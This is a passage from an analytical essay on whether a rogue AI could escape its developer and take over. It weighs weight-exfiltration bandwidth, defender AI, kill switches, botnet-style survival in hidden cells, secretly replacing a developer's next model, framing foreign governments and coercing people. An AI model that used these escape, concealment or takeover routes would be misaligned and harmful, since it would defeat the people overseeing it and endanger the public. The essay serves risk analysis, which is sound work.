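The developer also benefits at that stage because the weights of a large model are hard to move quickly. Sable's eight terabytes would take about 18 hours to transfer over a link of one gigabit per second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic from the servers that held the weights at 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take 74 days. An AI might compress the file or find another way out, but better hacking would not increase the link's capacity.

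### Defenders with their own AI

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders have already coped with one large improvement in the ability to find flaws. In their follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that automated testing tools have been "superhuman" at this task for years. Anyone could download the tools, including criminals, but defenders used them too, knew their own systems better and fixed the flaws they found.

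They admit that the early internet was unsafe while this was going on. Teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI to cause another difficult period that puts schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies in real danger, and they want governments to pay for testing and repair there. They think restricting access to advanced models would gain only a few months, because open-weight models are not far behind.

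This barrier would hold against a more skilled attacker if the defenders' AI improved equally fast, but even a small gap between the attacker's skill and the defenders' may be enough to defeat it. A company that had used GPT-5.6 Sol to check a network like the one in the Zero Energy simulation might have wrongly concluded that the network was secure against the Astra models. If the attacker is the newest model at a leading AI company, defenders outside the company may have nothing as good, and the company's own defenders may be relying on copies of that same model.

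On Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among many companies and governments with AI would stop any one of them from bringing down civilisation only if enough of the AIs were on people's side. Rival systems trained by similar methods could be misaligned in similar ways, and they might gain more by cooperating with one another than by defending people.

### Disconnecting networks and cutting power

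If the attacker gets past everything else, people can still try to switch it off, since no program runs without electricity. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that there is no single off switch. Companies could turn off individual servers, while a strong AI would run across many computers and systems.

Small disconnections, such as ConnectWise's shutdown of its backup service, are routine. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer 2025, RAND) considers three much more drastic measures against an AI that has already spread around the world: a global internet shutdown, an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI. In principle, one government could use any of them quickly and without anyone else's agreement.

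112.ua's *How to Kill a Rogue AI* says that a shutdown might involve interfering with the protocols that pass data between networks. The internet has so many cables and backup routes that cutting it off completely could be practically impossible. An electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics over a wide area. When the United States set off a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific in 1962, streetlights went out in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. A pulse strong enough to destroy an AI's servers would probably also wreck equipment in hospitals, water systems and power stations.

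The harm to society from shutting down every data centre is hardest to justify when the AI is small. An AI running on 1,000 H100s would use about one in every 15,700 of the world's AI chips, measured in H100 equivalents. Cutting power to every data centre would stop it, but would also stop all the other work done on those chips and the payment, hospital and government systems in the same buildings. Copies stored on disks would survive and could start again when the power returned. An AI that had taken over most of one large data centre would be a much easier target.

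More skill could help the AI delay the decision. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they had to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. An AI that passed its attacks off as a foreign government's could gain time, and might provoke retaliation against the wrong country.

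### Surviving on stolen machines

How strong the barriers look depends partly on the AI's goal. To survive outside its developer's control, an AI needs only a few suitable servers at any time, and it can choose whose to use. It can avoid isolated networks, make no attempt to break encryption, and move on from any company that watches its systems closely. The criminals' record is good evidence for this outcome because criminals can also choose the easiest victims.

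In the debate over whether anyone would sell GPUs to a rogue AI, the middle view was that such AIs would be hard to eliminate but that the world could shut them out of most of the GPU supply. One participant imagined dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own servers and way of hiding, so that finding one would not automatically lead investigators to the others. The participant compared them to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments have struggled to wipe out despite great effort. Botnet takedowns and frozen funds would keep such an AI short of computers and money, but probably would not eliminate it.

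A critic of this view replied that rogue AIs would soon become irrelevant, because to keep up they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies improve their models, with a tiny fraction of the computing power. A defender answered that this would change if governments decided to slow AI development down, because the companies would obey but the rogue AIs would not. The defender roughly guessed that powerful rogue AIs might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. The critic thought that a world able to agree on such a slowdown could also agree to cut rogue AIs off from most of their computing power.

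### Matching a large company

An AI would have to steal far more computing power to match a leading AI company. One of the largest data centres holds about 300,000 GPUs, so an AI that took ten in each break-in would need 30,000 break-ins to get as many. Even if each break-in had only a 0.01% chance of being exposed, the AI would have about a 5% chance of remaining unnoticed throughout.

The AI would therefore have to keep its machines after people had discovered the campaign. Keeping expensive GPU servers would be much harder than keeping cheap TV boxes, because their owners have good reason to want them back. Evidence that an AI could survive on stolen machines doesn't show that it could keep hundreds of thousands of them.

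Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reply to this in the Sable scenario. An AI that secretly replaces its developer's next model doesn't have to collect GPUs a few at a time, because the company will run the new model on its own hardware. Botnets, ransomware and crypto thefts provide little evidence about how likely such a replacement is. The likelihood depends on security inside a few AI companies, and on whether their staff would notice tampering with the weights or logs.

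### Overpowering states

Governments have armies, courts and control over territory, which an AI could not take just by breaking into computers. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* takes the argument beyond hacking and considers technologies that an advanced AI might develop.

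Nuclear weapons are one barrier. Two guests interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez argue that a country using AI to target strikes on a nuclear rival could not destroy command bunkers 700 metres underground. They consider the digital networks connecting leaders to their weapons more vulnerable, but think that even with AI, a country would find it extremely difficult to be almost certain of disarming its rival. An attack that disabled 95% of 1,000 warheads would leave 50. An AI has no cities to lose, so it might fear retaliation less than a government would, but it would still need electricity and working chips.

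Byrnes thinks an AI could get around such obstacles by controlling people. In a discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, he suggested that within days or weeks a superintelligence could earn or steal a lot of money and hack into nearly every computer system in the world. It could then hire, bribe, trick or threaten people to get them to carry out tasks, including releasing new pandemics. His opponent replied that the AI would destroy the industry it depended on. Power grids would fail within days or weeks without people to maintain them, and so would the AI's servers.

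Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which everyone dies at once, leaving a single AI with one chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots gather more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots from scavenged parts. His opponent agreed that an AI that did not need the grid could rebuild industry slowly and painfully, but expected the first dangerous AIs to need much more computing power and therefore to depend on human industry for months or years. If the opponent is right, an AI that stole every password in the world would still need people to run its power stations, and people could use that time to fight back.
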